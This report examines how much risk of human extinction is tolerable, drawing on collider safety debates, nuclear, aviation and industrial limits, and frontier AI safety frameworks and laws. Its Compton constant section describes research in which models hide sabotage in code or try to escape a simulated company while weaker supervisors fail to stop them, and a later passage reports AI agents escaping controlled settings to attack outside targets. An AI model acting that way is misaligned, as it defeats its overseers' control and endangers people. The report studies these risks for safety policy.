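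Some people at Brookhaven and CERN preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. The main bound from Dar's team narrowly fails this test, at 2 in a billion a year, and the Brookhaven team's most cautious bound fails it by a factor of 1,000. Kent rejects the test in any case. Nearly everyone alive will die of natural causes within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by saying that these deaths were few compared with the natural ones. The same reply applies to anyone who defends a risk from AI by comparing it with the risk from asteroids or volcanoes.

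### When the safety argument may be wrong

A safety report can put the risk at 1 in a billion and still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks the chance of a mistake matters more than the reported figure. The full probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

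Suppose the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a 1-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, a thousand times the reported risk. Lowering the reported figure makes almost no difference to the total. Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a CERN physicist once spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>, but nobody's reasoning is that reliable.

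Johnson cites research suggesting that as many as 1 in 100 life sciences articles may contain errors serious enough to justify retraction. Physicists presumably check a report on the end of the world more carefully, but nuclear weapons scientists have made serious errors too. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, for which Los Alamos predicted a yield of 5 megatons. The scientists had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing to the yield. It contributed more than the form they were relying on, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. Before Trinity, the scientists had checked the ignition problem in secret, without outside review, and they wanted the bomb to work. Ord suggests that a second team should have worked on the problem independently, and that another group should have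 been assigned to argue against the test.

This makes Kent's limit of 10<sup>-15</sup> hard to apply. If a safety argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk can meet the limit only if it would be below 10<sup>-12</sup> even when the argument is flawed. No single report can show that. A regulator who adopted the limit would have to ban every activity that could conceivably cause extinction, or accept without proof that the risk was low enough.

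Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that nobody knows of a way a falling pencil could do that, and that holding on to it is just as likely to cause a disaster. They add that their method matters even to someone who mostly doubts it. In the example above, a reader who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should put the risk at about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

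### CERN in 2008

CERN faced the same questions before it started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. It did not publish a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Five physicists, four of them from CERN, reviewed the possible dangers and concluded that there were none. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) argued that cosmic rays regularly cause more energetic collisions than the LHC can, and that the Earth, the Sun and much denser stars have survived them.

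The dense stars mattered because the simpler argument had a gap. A microscopic black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly through the Earth, whereas one made in a collider might move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes of this kind, and these stars still exist. The group also expected any such black hole to evaporate almost immediately.

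Johnson describes how physicists' reasons for dismissing the black hole risk changed over the years. They first said that colliders were too weak to make black holes. When new theories suggested that the LHC might make them, physicists argued that the black holes would evaporate, which nobody had observed, and later relied on evidence from stars. The evidence from stars may well be conclusive. But when experts keep a conclusion while replacing the arguments for it, outsiders have some reason to ask how likely the current arguments are to fail. Kent had recommended agreeing on an acceptable risk well in advance and consulting experts with no stake in the experiment, but CERN did neither.

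### The Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology named a measure of AI risk after Compton. Their paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), defines the Compton constant as the probability that superintelligent AI escapes human control. Tegmark told the Guardian that companies should have to calculate it before they release such a system, and that his own calculations gave 90% (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, 2025).

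Later accounts have misreported Compton's limit. Buck's article gives it as 3 in a million, but the paper gives 3 in 100,000, which is ten times looser, and the Guardian gives 1 in 3 million, which is nine times stricter.

The paper measures how well weaker language models can supervise stronger ones in four games. One side, the "Guard", tries to catch or contain the other, the "Houdini". The researchers played many models against each other and rated them with the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score about 9% of the points. They then related each model's skill at a game to its general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

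From these results they calculated how well a chain of supervision would work. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. With the best number of steps, and a target 400 points above the first supervisor, the estimates were:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
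|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Three of the four failure rates are close to 90%, which is probably where Tegmark's figure comes from. The fourth, for Debate, is still almost 50%.

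These are failure rates in games, and turning them into a forecast requires several assumptions. The researchers told the models to misbehave, so the results don't show how often a model would try to escape of its own accord. In Wargames another language model decided whether the escape had worked, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. The calculation also assumes that the steps in the chain are independent and that the trends continue for models stronger than any tested. The result depends on the choice of 400 points too, because the chance of success generally falls as the gap widens, and nobody knows how wide the real gap would be. Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that their method would estimate the Compton constant if applied in more realistic settings, a more modest claim than the one in the Guardian.

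Before the Trinity test, Bethe could compare the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose, and show that the fire must go out. AI developers have no comparable theory of why a system more capable than people would stay under control. They also have no natural evidence that such systems are harmless, like the evidence cosmic rays provide for particle colliders.

The common objection that a large enough imagined disaster, however unlikely, could justify forbidding anything has less force against people who worry about AI. Price (2023) replies to it in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". Someone who thinks the risk is 1% doesn't need to settle whether the right limit is 10<sup>-9</sup> or 10<sup>-15</sup>, though a critic can still dispute the 1%.

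Engels and colleagues add that a single figure would not be enough if companies keep building such systems, because the risk accumulates. Häggström warns against judging each release separately for the same reason. With a 10% chance of permanent loss of control per attempt and one attempt a year, the chance of still being in control falls below half within seven years. At Compton's three in a million per attempt, reaching that point would take about 230,000 years.

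The paper doesn't propose a limit on the constant above which a company should stop. Tegmark hopes that if several companies calculate the constant and agree on its value, governments will find the political will to regulate. But if no limit has been agreed beforehand, a company can publish a figure of 1% and call it reassuring, much as the Brookhaven team did with 1 in 10,000.

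## How drafters of frontier AI thresholds have used other industries

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Brookhaven and CERN had not said in advance how much risk would be too much. HSE had set a numerical limit for intolerable risk at British industrial sites, but the Seoul text gave no number. It let companies define their thresholds by estimates of risk, but also by a model's capabilities, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it.

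Researchers, officials and companies have since drafted many thresholds for frontier AI. They often quote limits from aviation and nuclear power, but hardly any of them say what probability of catastrophe from AI would be tolerable.

### Risk thresholds with the numbers left blank

Koessler and colleagues published their proposal soon after the Seoul summit, and participants in a later OECD consultation recommended it more often than any other source. The proposal quotes aviation's one-in-a-billion figure and Britain's nuclear limits. Its own example of an AI threshold is that the chance of criminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, but it gives no values for X and Y.

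They do explain how a company could use such a threshold once it had one:

1. The company or its regulator decides how much risk to tolerate.
2. Researchers map the steps from a model's abilities to the harm, for example from giving advice about a pathogen to deaths in an epidemic.
3. They work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the tolerance, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
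4. From then on, the company mainly tests for that ability instead of estimating the risk each time.

Suppose a regulator tolerates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that a model helps somebody carry out a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Suppose also that ten groups a year would try, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of succeeding with the model's help. Without safeguards, the risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year, so the company needs safeguards that stop at least 90% of the attempts. But the success rate is a guess. If it were really 1 in 100, the same safeguards would leave a risk of about 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times the tolerance. If it were 1 in a million, the company would need no safeguards to meet the tolerance.

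Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, because the risk estimates are hard to get right. There have been few incidents to learn from, so the estimates rest mostly on risk models and expert judgement, and a company that wants to release a product has an incentive to estimate low. One remedy they suggest is to ask different experts about each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that nobody estimates the total risk directly.

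Nuclear regulation is a good precedent for this arrangement, but the NRC chose its health objectives first and then the measures that stand in for them. Most AI companies have adopted capability thresholds as stand-ins without choosing the underlying objective. Koessler and colleagues add that companies tend to ask whether a capability could cause great harm, not how likely it is to do so, which can make a capability threshold needlessly strict.

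They also doubt that copying another industry would give the right number, since AI's benefits may not be comparable with any other industry's. Shipping regulators, for example, borrowed aviation's figure for how much benefit to society outweighs one death, and measured that benefit by company revenue. An AI regulator who did the same would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

### What experts thought of borrowing

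In autumn 2024 the OECD invited 379 experts to say how far they agreed with 98 statements about AI thresholds, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report the answers of the 166 who took part, though not everyone answered every question:

| Statement, abridged | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
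| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy | 1.22 |
| Other industries' thresholds may not apply to AI | 0.82 |
| Risk thresholds should be based on other industries' | 0.61 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as no deployment | 0.00 |
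| Risk thresholds should be based on the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The surveyed experts mildly favoured borrowing from other industries and were slightly more confident that the borrowed thresholds might not fit. Those views are compatible if a precedent is only a starting point. On average, they did not support revealed preference, the method on which the argument for leniency depends. The survey didn't ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and most invitees belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts.

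The OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute took up the question again at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, in a session that included people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's account of the session quotes the one-in-a-billion figure under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that frontier AI is new, keeps changing and has many uses, so its risks are hard to estimate. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

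The reply is partly right, because the nuclear case supports discussing a tolerance for AI early. But it doesn't show that anyone could soon check whether a model meets that tolerance. The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, eleven years after the first full study of reactor risk, and engineers doing such studies could use records and tests of how often individual parts failed.

### Borrowing methods

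Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, have borrowed more from other industries than most drafters have. In 2025 Siméon Campos and colleagues adapted practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking into a framework for AI developers. A developer first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then pairs warning signs with safeguards. For example, if a model reaches a certain score on a test of hacking ability, the company's security must reach a certain level. The developer must use risk modelling to show that each pair keeps the risk within the stated tolerance, and it pauses if it can't provide the safeguard.

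*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same organisation, describes a version in which regulators compare the developer's estimates with a tolerance set beforehand, and use the result to decide whether the developer may deploy the system. It also surveys nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five combine probability estimates with tests that a system simply has to pass. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens, and regulators make banks show that they could survive a specified recession.

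The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, relies least on probabilities. It uses measurements, tests and records of where materials came from to certify that a hull will stay watertight, and it doesn't accept probability estimates as evidence because nobody can verify them. SUBSAFE is a precedent for refusing to put a number on risk, which is more or less what AI companies do, but the Navy demands physical evidence instead. An AI company's tests are much weaker evidence, since they can miss some of a model's abilities and can't reproduce everything that people will do with it.

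Touzet and colleagues conclude that some harms from AI are so severe that their probability "*must* be zero", and that regulators should require proof of safety against them. They accept that nobody can prove this for current models, and call for research into systems whose safety can be proved. But their precedents don't support a limit of zero. A reactor that passes the required tests can survive a list of specified accidents, but a meltdown is still possible, and the NRC's core damage benchmark allows for that. For risks to which a probability would apply, Touzet and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how much to tolerate.

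### Codes and laws

Policymakers have mostly passed the decision back to the companies. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Each company that signs must define and justify criteria for accepting its models' risks. It would normally use tiers based on capabilities and may add risk estimates. Ziosi and colleagues report that these estimates can be numerical, such as ranges of probability and of damage in euros, or verbal, such as "moderate" or "critical".

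The Code also requires a safety margin, in case tests underestimate a model, users find ways to improve it or safeguards fail. Nuclear engineers use margins for similar reasons. They can say how far a fuel temperature is below the permitted maximum, but a margin is hard to check when a company has described the limit only in words. Ziosi and colleagues found that company thresholds often lack a margin.

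American state legislation puts a number on the harm but not on its probability. California's SB-53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. HSE's rule for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it gives a frequency as well. Under SB-53, each company has to judge how probable a risk must be to count as material. Large developers must publish a framework that includes thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and they face fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the line at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, and forbade releases that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, without saying how large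 a risk was unreasonable.

The precise technical thresholds in AI laws are based on computing power. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it, and California's rules start at 10<sup>26</sup>. Koessler and colleagues consider computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk, suitable only for deciding which models need a closer look.

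### What the companies wrote

In their 2025 versions, none of the leading companies' frameworks gave a tolerable probability of catastrophe:

| Company | Harm to be avoided | Tolerable probability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Catastrophic harm; risks to be kept "below acceptable levels" | None |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None |
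| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", not defined | None |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | None |
| xAI | For misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage | None |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), another SaferAI study, reports that OpenAI's framework did include a numerical threshold for AI that improves itself. It set the threshold at the point where a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace continues for several months. This is a precise limit on capability, but it doesn't specify what chance of disaster OpenAI would accept. The study also reports that Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and declined to attach explicit criteria for accepting risk.

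The study scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, most of them based on the framework by Campos and colleagues. Scores ranged from 0% for a company that didn't mention the subject to 100% for one that met the highest standard. Two researchers split the initial scoring by criterion, and two others checked it for consistency. The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

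Risk tolerance was among the weakest areas. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Most companies described unacceptable outcomes at least vaguely, but none combined severity with probability. None documented how it had chosen its tolerance, and nearly all scored zero for seeking outside advice or public input on it. No company committed to a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as keeping the success rate of bypass attempts below 1%.

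The scores are limited as evidence. Stelling and colleagues judged only what companies had written, and SaferAI had helped one of the twelve, G42, write its framework. They also gave credit for a commitment whether or not it was wise, so a company could have raised its score by announcing that it would tolerate a 10% chance of extinction. But the most relevant finding here, that no framework stated a tolerable probability, hardly depends on the scoring.

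Later revisions haven't all made the commitments firmer. Anthropic's third version, released in February 2026, removed its commitment to pause unilaterally.

### Aviation's number applied to a car

Levy and Perl are an exception because they use a number borrowed from another industry. They want a public authority to set the acceptable failure rate because engineers can't derive it from the system's behaviour and the developer shouldn't choose it. They compare this rate to a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some deaths in return for mobility.

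For their example of a car's automatic brakes, they take aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour and divide it among possible causes of failure, such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. If *p* is the probability of failure under each condition and *w* is a weight for how often the car meets that condition, then

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ ≤ 10<sup>-9</sup>

Aviation's limit applies to each catastrophic failure separately, but Levy and Perl use it as the total limit for a single system. They therefore hold a car's automatic brakes to a limit 100 times stricter than the one for all of an airliner's systems combined. Their limit is also 100 times stricter than the EU's indicative figure for deaths caused by an entire driverless car, even though many braking failures would kill nobody.

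The limit is also far too strict for their method of checking it. They propose to average the failure rate over a sample of images and to use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far a sample average can stray from the true one. To be 99% confident that the average is no more than one in a billion too low, the number of images must be at least

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10<sup>-9</sup>)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>

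At a million images a second, that would take about 73,000 years. 2.3 million images would be enough for a margin of 1 in 1,000. So their main proposal, that a public body should choose the failure rate, is more useful than the rate they borrowed.

### Why drafters cite numbers they don't adopt

The main texts compare as follows:

| Text | What it takes from other industries | Tolerable probability for AI |
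|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Nothing specific | None |
| Koessler and colleagues, 2024 | Aviation and nuclear limits, as examples | Left blank |
| Paris session, 2025 | Aviation's limit, as an example | None |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Safety margins | Left to companies |
| California's SB-53, 2025 | Nothing specific | None |
| Touzet and colleagues, 2025 | Methods from five industries | Zero for the worst harms, otherwise left to policymakers |
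| Ziosi and colleagues, 2026 | Aviation and nuclear limits, as examples | Posed as an open problem |
| Levy and Perl, 2026 | Aviation's limit | One in a billion per hour, for a car's brakes |

The table makes the precedents look more widely studied than they are, because drafters have copied examples from one another, much as regulators copied one another's thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues took the aviation and nuclear limits, including the misleading phrase "per plant-year", from Koessler and colleagues. The aviation figure in the account of the Paris session also comes from Koessler and colleagues.

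Drafters cite other industries' numerical risk limits to show that a society can decide how much risk to accept and put the limit in writing. But they adopt capability thresholds for AI because a company can test whether a model gives useful advice on making a weapon, but can't reliably estimate the chance that somebody will use the advice to kill thousands of people. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, a strict numerical rule might ban a safe model or approve a dangerous one, and would look more scientific than it was.

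Stelling and colleagues answer that a company can't avoid having a risk tolerance. When it decides its safeguards are good enough to release a model, it accepts whatever risk remains. If it hasn't stated a limit, outsiders can't tell how much risk that is, or notice when the company starts to accept more. Koessler and colleagues agree that companies already make these choices implicitly, and think governments are the most legitimate bodies to make them.

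Risk is hard enough to estimate that a number shouldn't decide a release automatically, but that doesn't justify leaving the tolerance unstated. A promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels" gives readers no figure to compare with Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, which works out at about 1% a year. If Anthropic's policy had stated a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year, anyone could have asked how the company reconciled the two figures. Anthropic might have answered that Hubinger's estimate covered the whole industry and that its own share of the risk was much smaller, but it would have had to say how much smaller.

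Companies may also have a less respectable reason for leaving out a numerical risk tolerance. A precise commitment is easier to break, and breaking it can lead to a fine under SB-53. A company that publishes a tolerance also has to defend it to people who never agreed to bear the risk. Nuclear and aviation companies avoided most of this because regulators set the numbers for them.

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework before leaving the company, called in *The Atlantic* for AI laboratories to work more like the nuclear and aviation industries. He was writing after several incidents in which AI agents escaped their controlled settings and attacked outside targets. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he wants careful planning and layers of redundant safeguards, so that an inevitable human error "does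 not open a door to disaster". That week, leading AI executives met at the White House and said they had committed to internal controls and outside analysts instead of government rules.

Robinson's proposal borrows other industries' practices rather than their numerical limits, and a laboratory could start on it without estimating the risk of catastrophe. Extra layers of protection are worth having even if nobody knows exactly how much they help. But each layer takes time and money, so a laboratory still has to decide when it has enough. It has only its own standard to guide that decision, whereas aircraft manufacturers can use the limits set by the FAA.

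## What each precedent implies for the tolerable probability of extinction

AI policies have cited limits from other industries without calculating how much risk of human extinction those limits would allow. To find out, we have to convert each limit into a yearly probability, *p*, that AI kills all 8 billion people. Adrian Kent did this for radiation limits and arrived at 10<sup>-15</sup>. The conversions below are this report's own, and no regulator has endorsed them.

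### The conversions

Limits on individual risk apply directly to *p*, because each person's yearly risk of dying in an extinction is also *p*. Britain's limits for the public therefore give yearly limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and the American nuclear objective for prompt deaths gives 1 in 2 million. The EPA's cancer limits cover a lifetime, so we divide them by 70 to get yearly limits.

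Limits on societal risk shrink as the number of deaths grows. HSE's rule is that an accident killing 50 or more people may happen no more than once in 5,000 years. Extending it in inverse proportion to deaths takes two steps:

1. 1/5,000 × 50 = 0.01 expected deaths a year.
2. 0.01 / (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 1.25 × 10<sup>-12</sup> a year.

The Dutch rule for hazardous plants sets a limit of 10<sup>-3</sup>/N², where N is the number of deaths. For 8 billion deaths, *p* may be no more than 1.6 × 10<sup>-23</sup>. The FAA allows 1 expected casualty per 10,000 rocket launches, and dividing by 8 billion gives a limit of 1.25 × 10<sup>-14</sup> per launch. If each new AI model counts as a launch, the limit for a company that releases six a year is 7.5 × 10<sup>-14</sup> per year.

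Aviation limits each kind of catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour, but the tolerable probability of extinction this implies depends heavily on how AI is compared to aircraft. If frontier AI counts as one aircraft flying all year, the limit for each kind of failure is 8,760 × 10<sup>-9</sup> a year, or about 1 in 114,000. With 100 kinds of failure, the total is about 1 in 1,140. If a million copies of a model count as a million aircraft, the limit permits nearly nine expected extinctions a year from each kind of failure. None of these figures accounts for the number of deaths. If a crash kills 100 people and extinction kills 8 billion, holding expected deaths constant lowers the 1 in 114,000 to about 1 in 9 trillion.

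| Precedent | Calculation | Highest yearly *p* |
|---|---|---|
| World road deaths | 1.2 million ÷ 8 billion | 1.5 × 10<sup>-4</sup> |
| Britain, individual risk, upper limit | Direct | 10<sup>-4</sup> |
| Aviation, one aircraft, one kind of failure | 8,760 × 10<sup>-9</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| EPA, most exposed neighbour | 10<sup>-4</sup> ÷ 70 | 1.4 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| Britain, individual risk, lower boundary | Direct | 10<sup>-6</sup> |
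| US nuclear objective, prompt deaths | Direct | 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> |
| EPA, goal for most people | 10<sup>-6</sup> ÷ 70 | 1.4 × 10<sup>-8</sup> |
| Britain, 50-death rule, extended in proportion | 0.01 ÷ 8 billion | 1.25 × 10<sup>-12</sup> |
| US rocket launches, total casualties | 10<sup>-4</sup> ÷ 8 billion | 1.25 × 10<sup>-14</sup> per launch |
| Netherlands, societal risk | 10<sup>-3</sup> ÷ (8 billion)² | 1.6 × 10<sup>-23</sup> |

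The road figure comes from matching expected deaths, but it is close to Britain's limit on individual risk because dividing the world's road deaths by its population gives the average person's risk of dying on the road. Someone who argues that AI should be allowed to kill as many people, on average, as traffic does is in effect using an individual limit.

### The measure matters more than the industry

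People who argue about precedents tend to argue about industries, such as whether AI is more like a reactor or an airliner. The choice of measure usually makes a much larger difference:

| Change | Effect on *p* |
|---|---|
| From Britain's upper individual limit to the EPA's goal | 7,000 times stricter |
| From Britain's societal limit for dangerous goods to the US one for natural gas plants | 100 times stricter |
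| From HSE's upper individual limit to its societal limit | 80 million times stricter |
| From the FAA's individual limit for launches to its collective one | 80 million times stricter |
| Extending HSE's 50-death rule by the square of deaths, not in proportion | 160 million times stricter |
| Counting future lives, by Kent's estimate | 10 million times stricter |
| Dividing one limit equally among ten AI companies | 10 times stricter |

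Two people could both cite HSE and still disagree by a factor of 80 million.

The gap arises because the world has so many more people than the neighbourhood of a plant. Suppose a plant exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, so its expected deaths are 0.1 a year. If we apply the same individual risk to the world's 8 billion people, expected deaths rise to 800,000 a year. If we keep expected deaths at 0.1 a year instead, *p* falls to 1.25 × 10<sup>-11</sup>. The plant's regulator never had to choose between these two answers, which differ by a factor of 8 million, the ratio of the two populations.

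### Is it legitimate to extend the limits this far?

HSE warned that its 50-death rule might not suit even a burst dam, and extending it to extinction multiplies the deaths by 160 million. The officials who wrote these rules don't seem to have been thinking about disasters of that size, so 10<sup>-23</sup> reflects the Dutch formula more than what Dutch people would tolerate. Nobody could check that a risk was below such a limit either, since no safety argument is reliable enough. The natural risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year, is already 800 times the extended British limit.

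But using the individual limit alone isn't faithful to HSE either, because HSE also limits societal risk. The individual limit would allow extinction once in 10,000 years, while HSE allows an industrial accident with 50 deaths once in 5,000 years. It would hardly be consistent to make the limit for extinction only twice as strict as the limit for 50 deaths.

A more modest method applies the limit for accidents with 1,000 deaths directly to extinction, since a regulator should not allow extinction more often than such accidents. This gives a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 a year under Britain's limit for dangerous goods, 1 in a million under Hong Kong's limit and 1 in a billion under the Dutch and Swiss limits. These figures are too lenient because they treat extinction as no worse than 1,000 deaths, but they avoid the need to guess how steeply a limit should tighten between 1,000 deaths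 and 8 billion.

Individual limits also leave out whatever makes extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that a 2-in-100-million risk of death is comparable to an American's yearly risk from sharks, which doesn't worry most people. But if everyone faces that risk from a single event, the event would also prevent all future generations and destroy nearly every record of human culture. Kent suggests asking whether it would be far worse for everybody to die than for almost everybody to die. People who answer yes probably value future lives highly, and neither individual nor ordinary societal limits count those lives.

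There may also be an evolutionary reason for humanity to accept a lower risk of extinction than each person accepts of their own death. Growiec and Prettner (2026) observe in *The Economics of p(doom)* that births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

### Comparing the limits with estimates of the risk

Estimates of extinction risk cover different periods, so they also need converting. If the probability over *T* years is *P*, a constant yearly risk is

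p = 1 − (1 − P)<sup>1/T</sup>

The next table shows the ratio of each estimate to three of the limits, with "by 2100" taken as 75 years. A ratio below 1 means the estimate is within the limit.

| Estimate | Yearly risk | British individual limit | US nuclear objective | British societal limit, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 10% within ten years | 1 in 95 | 100 | 21,000 | 8 billion |
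| 1% within twenty years | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 400 million |
| AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,500 | 4 | 800 | 300 million |
| Expert forecasters in the tournament, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 40 million |
| Yann LeCun, 0.01%, taken as by 2100 | 1 in 750,000 | 0.01 | 3 | 1 million |

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calls the 1% estimate a reasonable benchmark. LeCun, an AI pioneer who dismisses the danger, put the risk below 0.01%, so the last row uses the upper limit of his estimate. Growiec and Prettner report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus also put the risk from AI at about 3% by 2100, though this includes near-extinction. They add that the figure may be too low because forecasters lose nothing by wrongly predicting that humanity will survive.

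The loosest limit in the conversion table is about 1 in 6,700 a year, which adds up to 1.1% over 75 years. If the risk by 2100 is 3% or more, AI is therefore too dangerous by the standard of every precedent, including road traffic. The same is true if the risk is 10% to 25%, as Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and others have estimated without giving a date, because even a 10% risk would have to be spread over about 700 years to meet the loosest limit. The only exception is to count many AI systems as aircraft, in which case the limit could permit any level of risk.

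Whether lower estimates are tolerable depends on the choice of precedent. The expert forecasters' 0.38% is within Britain's upper individual limit but 100 times too high for the American nuclear objective. LeCun's figure is also just within the EPA's limit for the most exposed neighbour, but it is a million times too high under the extended societal limit. The risk would have to be below about 10<sup>-23</sup> a year to satisfy every row.

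Even on the most lenient reading of British practice, a risk within the upper individual limit would be subject to ALARP. A 1 in 20,000 annual risk of extinction amounts to about 400,000 expected deaths a year. If preventing each death is worth £1 million, HSE's figure from 2001, removing the risk would be worth about £400 billion a year, and ALARP could require spending even more.

### Catastrophes short of extinction

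Some of the most alarming recent figures are for catastrophe rather than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts judged catastrophe most likely to come from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, and put the probability at 21.5% within five years. They thought practical, cost-effective safeguards would lower it to 12%. These figures are equivalent to yearly risks of 4.7% and 2.5%.

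A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial losses or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, so we can't infer from the survey how likely the experts thought a million deaths were. The experts also answered only about the risks they knew well, and Saeri and colleagues present the averages as summaries of belief, not as measured frequencies. Participants in forecasting tournaments estimated only a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030, but they defined it as a disaster that kills 800 million people.

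Suppose every catastrophe in the survey killed exactly a million people. At 4.7% a year, an average person's annual risk of dying in one would be about 1 in 170,000, well within Britain's upper limit for individual risk. But 4.7% is more than 200 times the annual probability that HSE allows for an accident killing 50 people. If that societal limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 100 million a year for a million deaths, and the survey's estimate would be about 5 million times the limit.

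Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". If the catastrophe would kill a million people, this is clearly true of frameworks that limit societal risk. A limit on individual risk could permit the same chance, because a million people are only 1 in 8,000 of the world's population. This is a good reason not to rely on an individual limit alone for AI.

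### Deriving a tolerance from the benefits

Economists have tried to calculate how much extinction risk would be worth taking for the benefits of AI, without borrowing a limit from another industry. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with a simple choice of how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow by *g* a year but has a probability δ of killing everyone each year. It is worth continuing as long as

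δ × v ≤ g

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. If AI raises growth to 10%, the highest risk worth taking at the start is 10%/6, or 1.7% a year. That is about 170 times Britain's upper individual limit.

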